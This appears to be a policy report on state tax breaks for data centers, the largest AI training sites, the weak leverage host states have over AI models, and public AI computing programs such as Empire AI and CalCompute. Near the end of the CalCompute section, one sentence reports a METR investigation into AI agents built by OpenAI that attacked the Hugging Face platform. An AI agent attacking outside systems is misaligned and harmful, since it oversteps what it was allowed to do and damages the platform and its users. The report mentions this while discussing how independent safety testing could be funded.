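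The lead in value added is larger, but part of it is profit, most of which leaves Georgia when the data center's shareholders are elsewhere. The model also counts a teacher's salary as a benefit but not what the students learn, which makes public spending look less valuable than it is. Neither estimate accounts for workers who would have found other jobs anyway.

Virginia's evaluators instead assumed that the state would raise income tax to replace the lost revenue, and estimated how many jobs this would destroy. This adjustment lowered their total by only about 8 jobs per $1 million, while Georgia's evaluators expected extra public spending to create 22 jobs per $1 million. An exemption with the same effects in both states would therefore look better in Virginia's evaluation than in Georgia's.

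These are estimates of what the money could have bought, not evidence that either state cut its schools or clinics. Justice and Shepherd knew of no cut in state spending that resulted from the exemption, and entered the reduction as zero. That is reasonable when an exemption costs $18 million, as Georgia's did in 2018. It is harder to defend when the cost approaches half a billion dollars, because the state has to make up a loss that large somewhere, even if nobody can trace a particular cut to the exemption.

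### The freezes and repeals of 2026

Yancey argued that the only way to know whether Virginia's exemption is a giveaway is to abolish it and see whether companies leave, which he thought was too drastic. Other states are now trying something similar by limiting their exemptions. NTU, which defends the exemptions, calls the new limits "mistakes with generational consequences".

Arizona has frozen its data center tax break for three years. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine has halted new sales tax breaks, but older agreements such as Amazon's 40-year deal should stay in place. Virginia has turned to a tax on electricity. Pennsylvania's repeal is unfinished, and changes in Texas and Washington State are still proposals. The Texas legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. In Georgia, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have suspended the exemption for the largest projects,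 and legislators were considering several bills in early 2026 to pause the exemption or end it early, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) covers data centers in the three counties around Seattle. Companies there saved an estimated $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026 and reported 53 new jobs with family-supporting wages. That is $800,000 per job if the tax break created all of them, and more if some would have existed anyway. The companies also supported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs and paid more property tax after refurbishing their buildings.

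Researchers could estimate both b and d from states that withdraw a tax break while others keep theirs. Suppose a state would have built 1,000 megawatts of data centers a year, and its neighbors 2,000. After the state freezes its tax break, it builds 700 and they build 2,270. The state lost 300 megawatts, so b is 30 percent. The neighbors gained 270 of them, so d is 90 percent, and the country lost only 30 megawatts.

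Evaluators would have to choose the comparison states carefully. If they used those same neighbors, which grew by 13.5 percent, to predict what the frozen state would have built, they would expect 1,135 megawatts instead of 1,000 and overstate the loss from the freeze as 435 megawatts. Distant states that kept their exemptions are a better guide to the general trend, and the neighbors' growth beyond that trend estimates relocation. Some projects would go to distant states too, so even this method could miss part of d.

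Timing is a bigger problem. A data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, and companies with projects under way in 2026 will mostly finish them. Others may have hurried to qualify before a deadline. A company that expects Arizona's freeze to end after three years might wait, and its delayed project would look like a lost one. Companies told JLARC that they compare costs over 15 to 20 years, so a temporary freeze could have a much smaller effect than a permanent repeal.

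The shortage of grid connections could completely hide the tax break's effect. If a company drops out of a queue for power and the next one takes its place, construction in the state won't fall, even though the tax break mattered to the first company. Virginia's electricity tax would be a separate test of how companies respond to the cost of running a data center rather than equipping it.

Evaluators should also count construction and power use, not announcements. Justice and Shepherd found that Georgia had 63 active data centers in December 2025, plus 35 under construction and 249 that companies had only announced. Companies can announce the same project in several states while they compare offers, so a fall in announcements after a freeze might be poor evidence of what anyone would have built.

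## The largest AI data centers and where AI capability sits

State audits group the sites where companies train AI models with data centers that run websites and office software. Researchers can study the largest AI sites individually because their users are public and satellite images show when construction began. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of 99 AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Sites in four places account for about 3.4 of the 99 data centers' combined 15.7 gigawatts: Abilene, Texas; New Carlisle, Indiana; Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nothing is running yet; and the area around Memphis, Tennessee, and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi.

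| Site | AI developers using it | Running now | Planned | Estimated cost when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | $73 billion |
| Richland Parish | Meta | None | 2,064 MW (2029) | $78 billion |
| Memphis, Colossus 1 | Anthropic | 340 MW | 340 MW | $13 billion |
| Memphis area, Colossus 2 | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | $58 billion |

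The megawatt figures cover the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The cost estimates are rougher. They come to about $38 billion per gigawatt at every site, so they are the power figures converted to dollars, not records of actual spending.

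### What each state offered, and when

Louisiana's tax break is the strongest candidate for a subsidy that decided where a data center was built. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (Riegel 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with 12 people involved. In early 2024 Meta was looking for a site in the South, and it talked to the power company, Entergy Louisiana, before it talked to the state. In February its representatives told Governor Jeff Landry that they were interested in a state-owned site in Richland Parish, but that the project was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption for servers and equipment. Texas, Mississippi, Alabama and Arkansas already had similar incentives.

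The legislature couldn't pass tax exemptions in that session, but it could pass rebates, so the House speaker took over a rural broadband bill, without telling its sponsor why, and rewrote it as a rebate for data centers. Landry signed it in June, lawmakers turned the rebate into an exemption in November, and Meta announced the project in December. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the first land clearing to later that month.

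Louisiana passed the exemption after Meta had found a site it liked but before the company committed. A company in that position has a strong incentive to call a tax break essential. Meta may well have meant it, since it could get the same terms in a neighboring state. In that case, the exemption moved a project that would otherwise have gone to another southern state. When Meta publicly explained its choice, it cited infrastructure, a reliable grid, a business-friendly climate and community partners.

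Abilene agreed to its first tax breaks before any AI company was involved. The city and county signed property tax abatements in 2021 with Lancium, an energy and land developer that planned two buildings costing $3.4 billion, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an economic development award entry. Lancium later leased part of the land to Crusoe, which is building data centers there for Oracle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates land clearing to May 2024. In 2025 the city and county extended the abatements to eight buildings and $47 billion of investment. The extension can't explain the first two buildings, but it may have influenced the other six.

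Crusoe chose Abilene mostly for its electricity. In McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, says the company chose the site because the region had built a lot of wind power that the grid couldn't always absorb, so prices at congested spots often went negative. The site also came with a 1.2-gigawatt grid connection, and insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) says that low-carbon energy "factored heavily" in the decision.

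Construction of a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, began before St. Joseph County approved subsidies for it. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that crews were clearing land in February 2024. Indiana announced its deal with Amazon, which owns the site's chips, that April, although the two could have agreed on terms privately long before. The county approved its own package in August, when buildings were already going up. Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project* quotes Amy Drake, a councilor who voted against the package, as saying that the project would probably happen anyway and "in fact, it already is". The county's package was worth about $1.9 billion, compared with $98 million for the credits and grants the state had itemized, though the state also waived sales tax for 50 years.

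Amazon had made its plans conditional on long-term energy agreements, according to IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024), the state development agency's announcement.

Of these sites, Memphis comes closest to having no subsidy. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), "took no incentives from the State". Musk said the company chose the site for speed. He had been quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*, so the company looked for an empty factory in good condition and found one that Electrolux had left. xAI had the computers running within 122 days.

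The claim of "no incentives" is hard to verify, however. Tennessee waives sales tax on computer equipment for any data center that invests at least $100 million and creates 15 jobs. States Newsroom's *Nashville lawmaker proposes pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026) reports that the state has issued 25 of these exemptions and won't name the holders. Local taxes may also have been low. The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* estimated the combined city and county bill at over $30 million on a reported investment of $12 billion, and concluded that this amounted to a tax break, though xAI hadn't formally received one.

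Across the border in Southaven, xAI did get state help. The Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) lists a sales tax exemption and local agreements to pay a fee in place of property tax. But xAI had already bought the building and a nearby power plant, and expected to start operating within about a month. Bill Cork, the head of the state's development agency, said the company asked for no special treatment and used existing incentives (Corder and Tyson, *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*, 2026).

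### A tax break measured in months of electricity

The table converts each tax break into a share of project cost so that it can be compared with the value of getting power early. It assumes that equipment makes up 68 percent of the cost, as in JLARC's study of Virginia. The true share is probably higher for AI sites.

| Site | What the estimate includes | Share of project cost | Equivalent delay with equipment idle |
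|---|---|---|---|
| Richland Parish | State and local sales tax of 9.56 percent | 6.5 percent | 6 months |
| Abilene | State sales tax of 6.25 percent, city property tax abatement | 6 percent | 5 months |
| New Carlisle | State sales tax of 7 percent, state credits, county package | 11 percent | 10 months |

Fortune (2026) uses this Louisiana rate in reporting a Sherwood News estimate that Meta would save about $3.3 billion on $35 billion of chips. The row leaves out Meta's property tax agreement. It also predates most of the project. Meta has raised its commitment from $10 billion to more than $50 billion, and state officials haven't said what the exemption on the new phase is worth, according to KPEL, a local radio station.

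The estimate for Abilene relies on more assumptions. The Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers* says applications are confidential, so the table assumes the site qualifies. Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026) put the city's abatement at 85 percent in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. The city expects $22.6 million a year from the completed site. If that is the remaining 15 percent, the city is waiving about $128 million a year, which has a present value of roughly $860 million over ten years at an 8 percent discount rate. The county's abatement would add to this.

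The $1.9 billion in savings at New Carlisle is 17 percent of the $11 billion Amazon originally announced, but it arrives over 35 years. If the savings are spread evenly and discounted at the same rate, their present value is about $630 million, or 6 percent of the $11 billion.

The last column assumes the equipment lasts five years, so each idle month wastes a sixtieth of its cost. A 6.25 percent sales tax then costs a company as much as a delay of just under four months (6.25 percent of 60). By this measure, the 14 to 20 months xAI saved by using an empty factory were worth more than any tax break in the table. Build times can differ by even more, as Epoch AI found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to reaching one gigawatt.

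Assuming that equipment sits idle makes electricity look more important relative to tax breaks, though. A company that knows its power will be late can order its chips later and lose only the profit it would have made in the meantime. If that profit were 25 percent of the equipment's cost over five years, each month of delay would cost a quarter as much, and Louisiana's exemption would be worth about 23 months of delay instead of 6. A tax break of that size could outweigh all but the longest delays.

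Companies' behavior suggests they put the cost of waiting nearer the high end. xAI ran its first Memphis computers on temporary gas turbines before it had a new substation, and began taking 150 megawatts from the substation in May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). OpenAI's other planned sites in Texas and New Mexico rely on power plants built alongside them, which Epoch AI describes as a way around long queues for grid connections.

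The price of electricity matters much less than how soon it is available. A site with one gigawatt of computers uses roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, including cooling. If its power were $10 per megawatt-hour cheaper than at a competing site, it would save $80 million a year, or $400 million over five years. Texas's sales tax exemption on the site's equipment is worth about $1.6 billion. So Abilene's cheap wind power alone would not outweigh a good tax break elsewhere, but getting power a year earlier probably would.

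A reasonable guess is that the availability of electricity decides which places a company considers, and a tax break can then decide between places that could supply it at about the same time. Richland Parish fits this guess, since Entergy could supply the electricity and utilities in neighboring states presumably could too. Memphis also fits, because no other site could have been ready as quickly.

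It remains a guess, because the four cases can't give a but-for share. All five states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, so none shows what companies do without an exemption. The four projects are also among the largest in the country that went ahead, and nobody has published the finalists each one beat. Only Meta knows where it would have built if Louisiana had refused, which would be the obvious comparison. Where turbines and grid connections are scarce, even the size of these sites doesn't show a national gain, since they may have displaced projects elsewhere.

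### Where the models are made

All five developers in the table of sites have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor are in San Francisco, Meta is in Menlo Park, and xAI is "headquartered in Silicon Valley", according to Mississippi's announcement. The computers they use are in Texas, Indiana, Tennessee and Mississippi, with more on the way in Louisiana. The states with the most large AI sites in Epoch AI's data are Texas (15), Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each).

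Headquarters are a crude measure, since these companies also have research offices elsewhere, but Brookings' wider measures also show AI concentrated in the Bay Area. Brookings puts the area's share of AI-related job postings at 13 percent. That figure includes postings from every company that wants AI skills, including banks and hospitals, so the area's share of the people who build leading models is almost certainly much larger.

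Two years on, hosting these sites doesn't appear to have changed this. None of the announcements for the four sites promises a research team. Abilene's award entry describes more than 400 jobs, from IT professionals and engineers to entry-level technicians and logistics coordinators. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes training in skilled trades and data center operations, and projects about 1,000 permanent jobs, or about one for every $50 million invested.

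The Memphis chamber of commerce expected xAI to attract other major AI companies, and wrote that xAI wanted to be seen as a Memphis company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity at that Memphis site. Both companies are Bay Area developers, and neither needed to move its researchers to Tennessee to use the site.

Two years is a short time, but Northern Virginia has hosted data centers for decades and still isn't where companies develop leading models.

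### Why a host has little say over the model

A developer in San Francisco can start, monitor and stop a training run in Abilene without leaving the office. The developer also chooses the data, the training method, the safety tests and the release date. Training produces a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A one-terabyte file takes less than two minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit connection. After that, the model can run anywhere, so the host state has no leverage left if it objects to the model.

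Several contracts separate the governments subsidizing the Abilene data center from OpenAI. Abilene's city and county made their agreements with Lancium and its development partners. Crusoe builds for Oracle, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses. The terms of Texas's tax exemption cover buildings, investment and jobs, so if OpenAI broke a promise about how it tests its models, nobody would breach them.

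Hosting data centers doesn't make AI cheaper for residents either, and the state may not collect tax on the profits. Mississippi has waived corporate income, franchise and sales taxes on xAI's development, according to The Independent.

Developers also spread their work across several sites. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips in Indiana and SpaceXAI's in Memphis. If one state tried to impose conditions on a model, a developer with capacity elsewhere could move the work, at some cost, instead of accepting them.

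### What host states do get

Supporters of these deals can argue that a region can gain from housing a model without controlling it. Their strongest argument is local tax revenue. Abilene expects $22.6 million a year, equal to 32 percent of the city's 2025 property tax budget, and the county expects $18 million, or 25 percent of its own. New Carlisle's county waived nearly three-quarters of Amazon's tax bill and still expects to collect $722 million over 35 years. In Tennessee, xAI paid Shelby County $12.5 million in property tax for 2025, and The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double* reports a projection of almost $28 million as the second site joins the tax rolls. Richland Parish has used extra sales tax from the construction boom to give teachers large bonuses.

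These are large sums for small places, but most of the tax revenue comes later, and renters are already paying more. Hunt and colleagues report that average rent in Abilene rose by nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, as thousands of construction workers arrived. A local university said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. Some downtown businesses had more customers, while others noticed no difference. The city already had a housing shortage, so the data centers may not explain the whole increase, and rents could fall when the builders leave.

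Workers also gain real but narrow skills. An electrician who learns to wire a gigawatt-scale site in Louisiana can use that experience at the next one. This helps the region host AI but does little to help it develop AI.

Legal leverage is the most interesting of the three claims, because a data center can't run without a state's permission to burn gas, draw water and connect to the grid. Louisiana has begun to use this leverage. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Data Center in Louisiana* describes an order Landry issued in June 2026 that sets standards for electricity bills, grid reliability, local taxes and transparency, which large projects must meet before the state will certify them. None of those standards concerns AI models, and a company can sometimes avoid a state's rules by putting equipment in a neighboring state. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI put gas turbines for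 its Memphis site just inside Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

Companies settle terms with a state before they build, because in principle the state's bargaining position should improve once they have put tens of billions of dollars into a site they can't move. Meta asked for local zoning changes to guarantee that a future parish government couldn't disrupt its use of the land, and its sales tax exemption runs for 20 years. Amazon's exemption in Indiana runs for 50 years. A state that wanted influence over AI itself would have to ask for it in the same negotiation, for example by requiring the developer to set aside computing time for university researchers or let outside experts test its models. The published terms for the four sites include no requirements like these.

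States can also regulate AI products sold to their residents without hosting any data centers. Hosting one mainly adds authority over its turbines, water and land use, which matters a great deal to people living nearby but has very little effect on what the AI model does.

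## Public AI computing programs and the drift toward commercial aims

Public compute is appealing because a state that buys its own computers can choose who uses them and could reserve time for research on making AI safe. It gets no say in what the computers do when it subsidizes a company's data center. New York's Empire AI is the best-documented state program. California has passed a law giving its own program a safety purpose but hasn't paid for any computers.

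### Empire AI's money and computers

Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI in April 2024, and the University at Buffalo (2025) puts the program's public and private funding at more than $500 million. The founding members are Columbia, Cornell, New York University (NYU), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York (CUNY) and the Flatiron Institute, a research center run by the Simons Foundation. Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Rochester joined in 2025. The largest donors are foundations. The Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) puts its own contribution at $75 million.

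| Phase | In use from | Construction and equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | October 2024 | $14 million | 104 at first, now 192 |
| Beta | August 2026 | $42 million | 288, of a newer type |
| Gamma | Late summer 2028 (expected) | $140 million | – |

The costs come from *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), which the support group Friends of Empire AI commissioned from the consulting firm HR&A Advisors. HR&A expected Gamma in 2027, but the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028. Beta opened about eight months late, with more than 300 projects waiting for it, according to SUNY.

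Work on Gamma's $74.5 million building began in November 2026, four months after Hochul paused state permits for new hyperscale data centers. Obando (2026), in *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*, reports that the research facility is exempt from the pause. The building will supply up to 15 megawatts of computing power (Buffalo Rising, *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB*, 2026), about a seventieth of the capacity already running at the New Carlisle site in Indiana.

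Empire AI is still large by academic standards. It counts an hour on a Beta chip as two hours on an Alpha chip, so its two machines together are equivalent to about 770 Alpha chips. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimated that the federal pilot program for sharing AI computing with researchers had the equivalent of about 5,000 such chips, probably too few for the whole country. New York alone now has about 15 percent as many.

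Columbia University's user guide, *Empire AI*, lists 700,000 service units a year for each of the nine member universities and medical schools. One unit buys an hour on an Alpha chip and costs 50 cents. An hour on a Beta chip takes two units, so it costs $1, a third of the market rent assumed earlier for startup grants. Columbia pays half the cost for its own researchers. A new Columbia project can start with up to 2,000 units, enough to run eight Beta chips for about five days. A researcher could use that to test or adapt an existing model, but not to train a large one from scratch.

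### Looking for safety work

By November 2025, Empire AI had supported 139 projects, which HR&A Advisors sorted into technology and digital media (52), biotech and life sciences (47), and advanced manufacturing and clean technology (40). These categories are industries New York wants to promote, so they don't show how much of the work concerned AI safety. A project that tested chatbots for dangerous behavior and one that composed music would both count as technology and digital media.

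The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Projects at UB* describes 27 projects, none of which is about AI safety or alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The closest is an attempt to reduce security flaws in AI-written code. Another project tests how well generative AI reasons about diseases and clinical trials. Most of the rest are in medicine, materials and agriculture, and three are in finance, including one that trains a model to predict the next trade on a stock market.

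If these 27 were a random sample, finding no safety projects among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 10 percent. But the sample is not random, because a university chose the projects to show off its work. Columbia, Cornell and NYU ran 77 of the 139 projects and have large computer science departments, so they are more likely places to find safety research.

Of the ten case studies in the HR&A Advisors report, one might qualify as safety work. Kilian Weinberger's team at Cornell is building a text model with a "regulation knob" that steers its answers using good and bad examples, and the report contrasts this with other alignment methods. Empire AI's *Research* page highlights eight more projects, none of them on safety, though one studies how artificial training data affects language models. Columbia's guide doesn't include safety among its example project categories.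 The Simons Foundation's $6 million call for Empire AI users covers mathematics, physics, biology, neuroscience and chemistry.

For now, Empire AI counts only as *possible* safety funding. Better evidence should come from the one-page report each project must file before it can get more computing time. Harrison (2025), in *Project reports and highlights*, tells researchers that Empire AI will publish these reports. Anyone could then count the safety projects by reading a few hundred pages.

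### How the impact analysis reaches $266 million

HR&A Advisors estimated that Empire AI could add $266 million a year to the productivity of research in New York. To get this figure, HR&A took the output of three industry groups, assumed what fraction of it each group spends on research, and multiplied the total research spending by 1.2 percentage points.

| Industry group | Output in New York, 2024 | Assumed research share | Research spending | Credited gain per year |
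|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and digital media | $143.1 billion | 10 percent | $14.3 billion | $172 million |
| Life sciences and health care | $40.7 billion | 12 percent | $4.9 billion | $59 million |
| Advanced manufacturing and clean technology | $73.4 billion | 4 percent | $2.9 billion | $35 million |
| All three | $257.2 billion | – | $22.1 billion | $266 million |

The 1.2 points are the gap between two growth rates. A 2022 study by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson projected productivity growth of at least 2.1 percent a year if AI transforms research, while US productivity grew an average of 0.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2024. Using this gap attributes to Empire AI the whole projected effect of AI on research in every company and university in these industries.

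That would be right only if every corporate laboratory in New York adopted AI because of a cluster that only academics can use, and none would have adopted it otherwise. HR&A calls the gain "potential", says it depends on Empire AI's tools becoming standard in these industries, and in an appendix attributes it to Empire AI together with "broader use of AI tools and infrastructure". In the summary, however, it presents the full amount as a return of more than five times the investment.

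Empire AI's $500 million, spread over ten years, is $50 million a year. To pay for itself, its 480-chip cluster would have to cause 19 percent of the $266 million annual gain from AI in research across New York's three most research-heavy industry groups. If it caused 1 percent, it would add $2.7 million a year, or about five cents for each dollar spent.

HR&A also made a mistake that lowers the figure. If productivity grows 1.2 points faster every year, the gains accumulate, and the second year's gain is about twice the first's. Ten years would then bring about $14.6 billion, not the report's $2.7 billion, so the estimate is not a careful upper limit either.

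The case studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. HR&A lists New York's $18.9 billion annual cost of caring for people with dementia as a cost that a study of a rare brain disorder in infants could help reduce. That figure is the total cost of care and doesn't show how much the study might reduce it.

In its construction estimate, HR&A expects $90 million of the $196 million spent by 2027 to stay in New York and support 750 job-years (one job-year is one job for one year). Most of the rest buys computing equipment made elsewhere. Like Georgia's and Virginia's job estimates, these figures are gross, so they don't subtract the construction jobs the state could have created by spending the money on something else.

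### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers who use Alpha gave HR&A very different accounts of what they would have done without it. Tian Zheng, a statistician at Columbia, said that one strand of climate research was possible only because of Empire AI. Thomas Grant at Buffalo would have used commercial cloud services, which are expensive and hard to get at that scale, so his project would probably have been smaller. At NYU, Christine Constantinople's laboratory could already do its work on the university's own computers, but a task that took a week there takes a day on Alpha. All three have an interest in keeping the machine, but their answers suggest that the share of work that depends on it varies a lot from project to project.

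Empire AI's history allows a better test. Its founding members had access from October 2024 and three more joined in 2025, so an evaluator could check whether AI research grew faster at the founders than at the newer members before the newer members joined. That period is short and the comparison group has three institutions, so this could only supplement a comparison with universities in other states.

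Comparing users with researchers whose requests were narrowly rejected would work only if members score proposals and keep the ones they reject. At Rochester, for example, the internal committee that reviews proposals would have to do this. Without those records, the published project reports will show what users achieved but not what they would have achieved anyway.

A national evaluation would also have to account for faculty who moved between universities. Robert Harrison, then Empire AI's interim director, told an audience that the return was already visible in faculty recruitment, with talented people choosing New York. HR&A quotes similar claims from the University of Florida and Stanford about their own machines. If every university buys a machine partly to attract the others' staff, they are competing with each other much as states compete for factories.

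### CalCompute: a safety purpose without a budget

California did this in the opposite order, setting a purpose for public compute before finding any money for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, sets up a 14-member group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The group includes representatives of universities, labor unions and public-interest groups. The law also calls for a report by January 1, 2027, on the cluster's costs, funding and governance, and on who should get to use it.

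All of this takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money, and it didn't. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was dropped from the state budget during the May 2026 review. An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. The consortium includes Empire AI and researchers from seven California universities.

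The consortium says it will publish a report by the legal deadline, and was still preparing it in early December. The California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the state's entry for the report, gives the due date but listed no filing in August. Even if the report arrives on time, it won't come from the body the law describes, which was to include labor and public-interest members appointed by legislative leaders. Those seats were one of the few safeguards for the program's purpose.

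In a report published on November 16, 2026, the agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute that would give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. This proposal is closer to earmarked safety computing than anything at Empire AI. The agency suggests funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, outside bodies that test models.

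Those organizations depend on SB 813, a bill that would have the agency certify them by January 2028. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the legislature finished passing the bill on August 30, but the article appeared before the governor's decision. Even with the governor's signature, the surcharge could raise little before 2028.

The surcharge might not raise much afterwards either. At 10 percent, developers would have to pay $420 million in fees for the surcharge to cover the cost of one machine like Beta. It looks more useful for running tests than for buying computers. The research group METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate what AI agents built by OpenAI did when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A 10 percent surcharge on $20 million in fees would pay for five such investigations.

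OpenAI gave METR those credits free, so the company under investigation also paid for the computing. A surcharge would still take money from developers, but a developer couldn't withhold it from a researcher it disliked. CalCompute could test models whose files anyone can download, but it would need the companies' cooperation to test their most advanced models, which run on their own servers.

Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports the agency's proposals but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what CalCompute is for. His main aim is to give universities, nonprofits and communities some control over a technology that a few companies dominate. The law includes both safety and wider control as aims, and lets whoever pays for the cluster choose between them.

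California is paying for commercial AI. In June, Governor Gavin Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. The University of California has a new deal with OpenAI for ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*, and the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million to build a more independent AI network.

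### Massachusetts, New Jersey and the federal hubs

Massachusetts set up an AI Hub in December 2024 with an openly economic purpose. Hall (2025) reports in *Massachusetts launches AI Models Innovation Challenge and statewide AI Hub* that the state and its partners will invest more than $100 million over five years in shared computing at Holyoke, for businesses as well as research institutions. The hub also offered grants of up to $1 million for AI models that speed up science, create commercial applications or benefit the public. Applicants had to contribute 25 percent themselves and could bring in companies as partners.

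New Jersey went further in sharing control with industry. Its AI Hub opened in 2025, and the founding partners are the state's development authority, Princeton University, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Microsoft and CoreWeave both rent out AI computing, which the hub's startups will need.

The federal government now wants more states to form partnerships. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), with about $100 million available and around ten awards expected in each round. A hub would get $4 million to $12 million over five years for coordination, technical staff and training. NSF does not pay for the computers, so the universities in each hub must find that money from states, donors, companies or their own budgets.

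The largest award would cover less than a third of what Beta cost. It could still persuade a state that was already close to buying computers, much as a state match helps a company that has won a federal award. But applicants must show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, which favors places like New York, where the award would pay for useful staff but no additional chips.

None of the goals, review criteria or measures of success in the NSF call mentions AI safety. They concern access, scientific discovery and training.

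### How a program drifts

Mission drift is gradual, and four features of these programs could each contribute to it.

Drift toward commercial aims is hard to notice when a program's legal purposes are broad. If those purposes include safety, equity, innovation and economic benefit, almost any project serves one of them. Officials can move all the computing time from safety tests to drug discovery without breaking a rule or a promise that outsiders could point to.

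Running costs, which HR&A left out of its analysis of Empire AI, make industry money attractive. If Gamma drew its full 15 megawatts all year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $8 million. SUNY has promised about $2.5 million a year for operations, and billing every service unit on Alpha and Beta would bring in about $3.2 million. Empire AI can cover the difference for now, because about $300 million of its funding is left after the construction and equipment that HR&A counted. Paying for the system will get harder in the early 2030s, when Gamma's chips wear out. If a company then offered to buy new ones in exchange for a quarter of the computing time, the offer would be hard to refuse.

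Award criteria can cause a less visible drift toward commercial aims. The University of Rochester's *Empire AI* (2025), a call for proposals, gives priority to projects with a plan for securing outside funding. Suppose that safety projects start with a fifth of a program's computing time, and that each renewal keeps only projects that can show outside funding and divides the time among them. If 80 percent of the other projects but only half of the safety projects qualify each time, safety's share falls to 13.5 percent after one renewal and to less than 6 percent after three, even though each decision followed a sensible rule.

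Measures of success add to the drift toward commercial aims, because managers try to increase whatever they report. Empire AI asks projects to list patents, publications, presentations, graduates and grant proposals. NSF's measures include "follow-on funding and translational work", the latter meaning work that turns research into something people can use. A researcher who shows that a popular model is unsafe may have a publication to report but no patent or investor.

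### Comparing founding promises with later calls

| Program | Founding purpose | Later criteria and measures | Drift toward commerce so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI | Public-interest AI, with safety, startups and jobs all mentioned | Outside funding, patents, publications, graduates | Little |
| CalCompute | AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable | Proposed use for independent safety tests | None, but it has no computers |
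| Massachusetts AI Hub | Economic growth through applied AI | Commercial applications among the stated aims | None, because commerce was an aim from the start |
| NSF hubs | Scientific discovery, access and training | Follow-on funding among the measures | Too early to tell |

Empire AI has had both commercial and safety aims since it was announced. Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* reports that Governor Hochul, in her original announcement, warned that the concentration of computing in large companies had "enormous implications for AI safety". She also said Empire AI would help universities launch startups and drive job growth. In early 2025 Empire AI described its members as pioneers of "safe, equitable, and accessible" research. The consortium's current home page, Empire AI's *AI Research for the Public Good*, refers to faster discovery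 and real-world problems but no longer mentions safety, though Columbia's guide still does.

A changed slogan is weak evidence of commercial drift, and the access rules suggest the opposite. Only faculty at member institutions can apply, so companies can't rent time. At the groundbreaking in November 2026, Hochul said the initiative aims for good, not profit, according to BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026). The industry money Columbia University has announced is a gift of just over $1 million from Google's charitable arm for research on preparing students for work with AI. That is about 0.2 percent of Empire AI's total funding. Rochester's preference for outside funding probably favors projects with federal grants more than those with company sponsors.

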